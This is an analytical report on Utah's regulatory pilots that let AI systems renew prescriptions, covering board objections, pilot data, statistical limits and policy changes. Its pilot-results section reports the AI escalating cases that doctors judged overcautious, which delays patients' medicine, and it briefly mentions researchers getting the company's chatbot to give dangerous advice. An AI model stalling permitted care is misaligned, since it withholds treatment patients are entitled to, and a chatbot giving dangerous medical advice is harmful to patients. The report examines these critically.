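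Expect Fitness will offer an online programme for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and other organs. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes it as physical therapy after childbirth. The AI will assess adult women, screen their symptoms and design individual exercise and care plans. It has no authority to prescribe medicine.

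Screening matters a great deal, even though exercises may seem safer than drugs. A woman whose symptoms come from an infection needs a doctor, and an exercise plan could delay her treatment. The Office's account of staged review covers only prescriptions sent to a pharmacy, so it does not specify who must approve an exercise plan or how many plans a clinician must check before the AI can issue them alone.

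## Do the agreements protect patients and produce useful evidence?

The argument for the renewal tests starts with access to care. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and 22.1 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. An AI system can renew an eligible prescription in minutes. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

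Both the Office and Doctronic cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he included patients who cannot afford the drug in that share.

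Supporters also value legal certainty, because an agreement puts in writing what a company may do. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that companies whose products break a current rule would argue that legislators probably never meant to block them.

The third argument is that lawmakers should see a product in use before they rewrite the law for everyone. The Office informs them through annual reports, and the state cites H.B. 452, the mental health chatbot law, as an early result. The Foundation for American Innovation also sees a political advantage, because an agency can sidestep interest groups that would lobby against each exemption in the legislature. But those groups may include people who know how a product could hurt patients.

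### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic test immediately, pending further discussion. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the Division of Professional Licensing, refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

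The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Boyd and Steinagel replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that the test incorporated many of their suggestions. They did not claim to have consulted the board. The board advises the Division, which had signed the contract almost six months before the letter.

The clinical objection was that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about whether the medicine still works and about its dose, side effects and interactions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians told the board that a renewal request can also reveal a worsening condition. The state answered that the AI must ask about the same matters and escalate complex cases, and that patients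 must still see a clinician at regular intervals.

That reply lists the AI's questions but gives no evidence that the answers are enough. The board may have been comparing the AI with an ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review, though it acknowledges that precise national data are limited.

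The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. Boyd and Steinagel denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances and said it did not promote private companies. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the January press release, in which the Utah Department of Commerce announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic, but the release is not evidence of a financial motive.

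The state declined to suspend the test because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but the board was mainly worried about the later stages, which allow the AI to renew prescriptions without that approval. Boyd and Steinagel said the AI would have to prove safe before moving to each new stage. They invited the board to review the results, comment on new proposals and suggest specialists, but did not offer it a veto.

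They also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board responded on 21 May by ratifying the letter unanimously in open session, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Its two public members, who had not signed the letter, also voted to ratify it.

### Should a renewal require the patient's health record?

Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that shows what pharmacies have dispensed. A health record can also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A woman renewing lisinopril may not know that a recent blood test showed declining kidney function, and Doctronic would not find that result in Surescripts.

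In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient agrees to a free remote appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, but a patient may decline both and give a reason.
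- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The Office recommended Option B. It argued that clinicians often prescribe without a full record, especially in emergency departments and through telehealth services. Utah pharmacists can provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the Office admitted that this comparison is "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the customer. Past records also matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's medicines mostly treat.

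A second argument was that the formulary already excludes the medicines for which a record matters most. But later in the same document, the Office proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before continuing to renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and a recent blood test before continuing to renew the diuretic chlorthalidone. This undermines the argument, because it suggests that the formulary still included medicines that need a record for safe renewal.

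The Office also feared that Option A would exclude people without a regular doctor. But those people could take the free appointment instead, so Option A would exclude only patients who refused the appointment or could not attend. The 22.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many would lose access.

Option B would at least show why patients decline. It is reasonable for vitamin D but weak for a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The Office's separate proposals for riskier drugs partly address this weakness by requiring doctors' visits as well as tests. For apixaban, a patient would get an initial 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90 and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.

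### Evidence before launch, liability and federal law

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published an early independent analysis, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, in *JAMA Health Forum*. Mello (2026) accepted that patients face real barriers to renewals and wrote that the test deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", but she found little evidence of how well the system worked before launch.

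Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The figure came from comparing the AI with clinicians on 500 past urgent care telehealth visits. A language model judged the matches without knowing which answers were the AI's, and human experts also reviewed cases. The treatment plans aligned in 496 of the 500 cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent.

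Both figures can be right, because different diagnoses may call for the same treatment. But the study did not test prescription renewals, which differ from planning treatment for a new problem such as a sore throat. When a patient has taken a blood thinner for two years, someone needs to notice what has changed.

Mello also objected that there were no plans to evaluate Doctronic's results independently or to publish them, according to Stanford Law School's summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The objection about publication was too strong, since the Utah Department of Commerce had promised in January to share findings publicly. The state published some findings in May and has since begun an independent review.

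The Utah Department of Commerce's contract with Doctronic (2026) preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Even without these terms, a patient's legal position would be uncertain. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided how responsible a company is for its AI's prescribing mistakes.

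Automatic renewal may also cause patients to miss a check-up, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this risk, but patients may still see a clinician less often than before.

Outside security researchers reported in March that they had gotten Doctronic's public chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, but the Utah test has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

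Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system meets the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) own definition of a medical device. Bressman (2026) reports in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Utah and the company say prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The two positions are compatible, since a state could decide who may prescribe while the FDA decides whether the software needs federal review. The FDA had not commented publicly by April 2026.

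### What the pilot data show

Only the Doctronic test appears to have produced published figures. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic rated the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages.

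In May the state published results for the first five months. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The last column applies them to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
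| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Doctor found escalation overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The first doctor did not accept 9 per cent of the recommended renewals because they needed more information, such as a laboratory result. The Office said of the escalations, in TechTarget, that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Overcaution is safer than too little caution, but it still delays some patients' medicine.

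Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and neither article gives the number of renewals, so the 91 per cent is hard to interpret. If it came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84 and 95 per cent. With 1,000, the range would be about 89 to 93 per cent.

The 97 per cent agreement figure is less impressive than it looks. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, but not the renewals that the first had approved. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

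The Office reported in slides for the board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*) that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A proper test would require two doctors to judge the same cases, including the easy ones, independently and without seeing the AI's answer.

The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI did not discover it, the doctor and the AI could agree on a dangerous renewal.

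### What 250 cases can prove

Legion Health's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI that passed with four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound.

Rare, serious errors are harder to rule out. If the chance of a serious error on each request is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 requests is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

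*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

If reviewers found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or about 12 in the next 1,000 requests. Finding none in all 1,250 cases would lower that upper limit to about 0.24 per cent, or roughly 1 in 400. These estimates assume that the cases are independent and that reviewers notice every serious error.

Even with more cases, the AI's agreement with a doctor would not show whether patients do better. To learn that, the state would need to track whether they miss fewer doses, keep their blood pressure under control and stay out of hospital. It would also need to compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, because people who choose an AI service may differ from those who do not. The January announcement included a promise to track adherence, safety and cost, but did not describe a comparison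 group.

### What changed after the criticism

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the Doctronic test and its reviews of new proposals. The office clearly made some of these changes in response to the criticism, but its reasons for others are less certain.

| Change | Link to the criticism |
|---|---|
| Medical Licensing Board working group reviews clinical proposals | Clear: it grew out of the dispute with the board |
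| Removal of flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine | Clear: the Office cited concerns from medical and pharmacy board members |
| Removal of butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines | Unknown: the Office gives no reason |
| Stronger health record requirements | Clear: the Office's memorandum addresses critics on this point |
| Revised liability terms | Likely: Mello criticised the old terms two months before the Office proposed changes |
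| Independent evaluation | Likely: Mello had criticised its absence |
| 250 prescriptions per medicine group instead of in total | Doubtful: Becker's Hospital Review reported a similar rule in January |

The working group took shape at a public meeting on 18 June. According to the Utah Medical Board, board member James Sutton complained at the meeting that discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The group gives doctors earlier input, but the Office and the Division still make the decisions.

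Counting each medicine group separately is a substantial improvement. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of common blood pressure drugs could have moved blood thinners into the second stage too, even if doctors had reviewed almost no blood thinner renewals. However, the statistical limits now apply within each group, and a group of rarely used medicines could take a long time to reach 250 renewals.

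Outside evaluators address the weakness of relying on Doctronic's doctors if the evaluators are independent enough. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health joined in October, apparently as evaluators, but they may not be fully independent. The State of Utah lists people from the University of Utah and Intermountain, as well as Mello, among the Office's healthcare advisers. The slides also mention about 40 new proposals, a heavy load for volunteer reviewers.

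### Other states and federal proposals

Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar relief programmes. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) warns that Arizona, Delaware and Texas could see similar disputes because they have not settled who oversees clinical AI. According to the Utah Medical Board, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said at the June meeting that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool for clinicians and does not cover AI that acts alone. They hoped to develop guidelines for Utah and other states.

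The Foundation for American Innovation supports Utah's model as a starting point, but warns that agreements with individual companies risk favouritism and require too much paperwork to expand easily. It favours eventually giving regulatory relief to any product that meets a published performance benchmark. Two companies offering the same prescription renewals would then face the same test, which Doctronic and Legion did not under their original agreements.

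Bressman wants to go further, with national standards that would require an AI to prove its competence before treating patients and to remain under supervision afterwards, as doctors do. He objects that companies in Utah set their own benchmarks and study performance after launch. The Office replies that it and the regulator must approve any benchmark, but his objection to studying performance after launch still holds, because the tests are meant to gather evidence from real patients. The Office is also considering a licensing model, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then monitor the AI during a "digital residency".

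A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which is closer to Utah's approach. According to Bressman, it had not left committee by April 2026. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has launched a programme to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. The programme supports development of the technology but does not relax the rules for a finished product.
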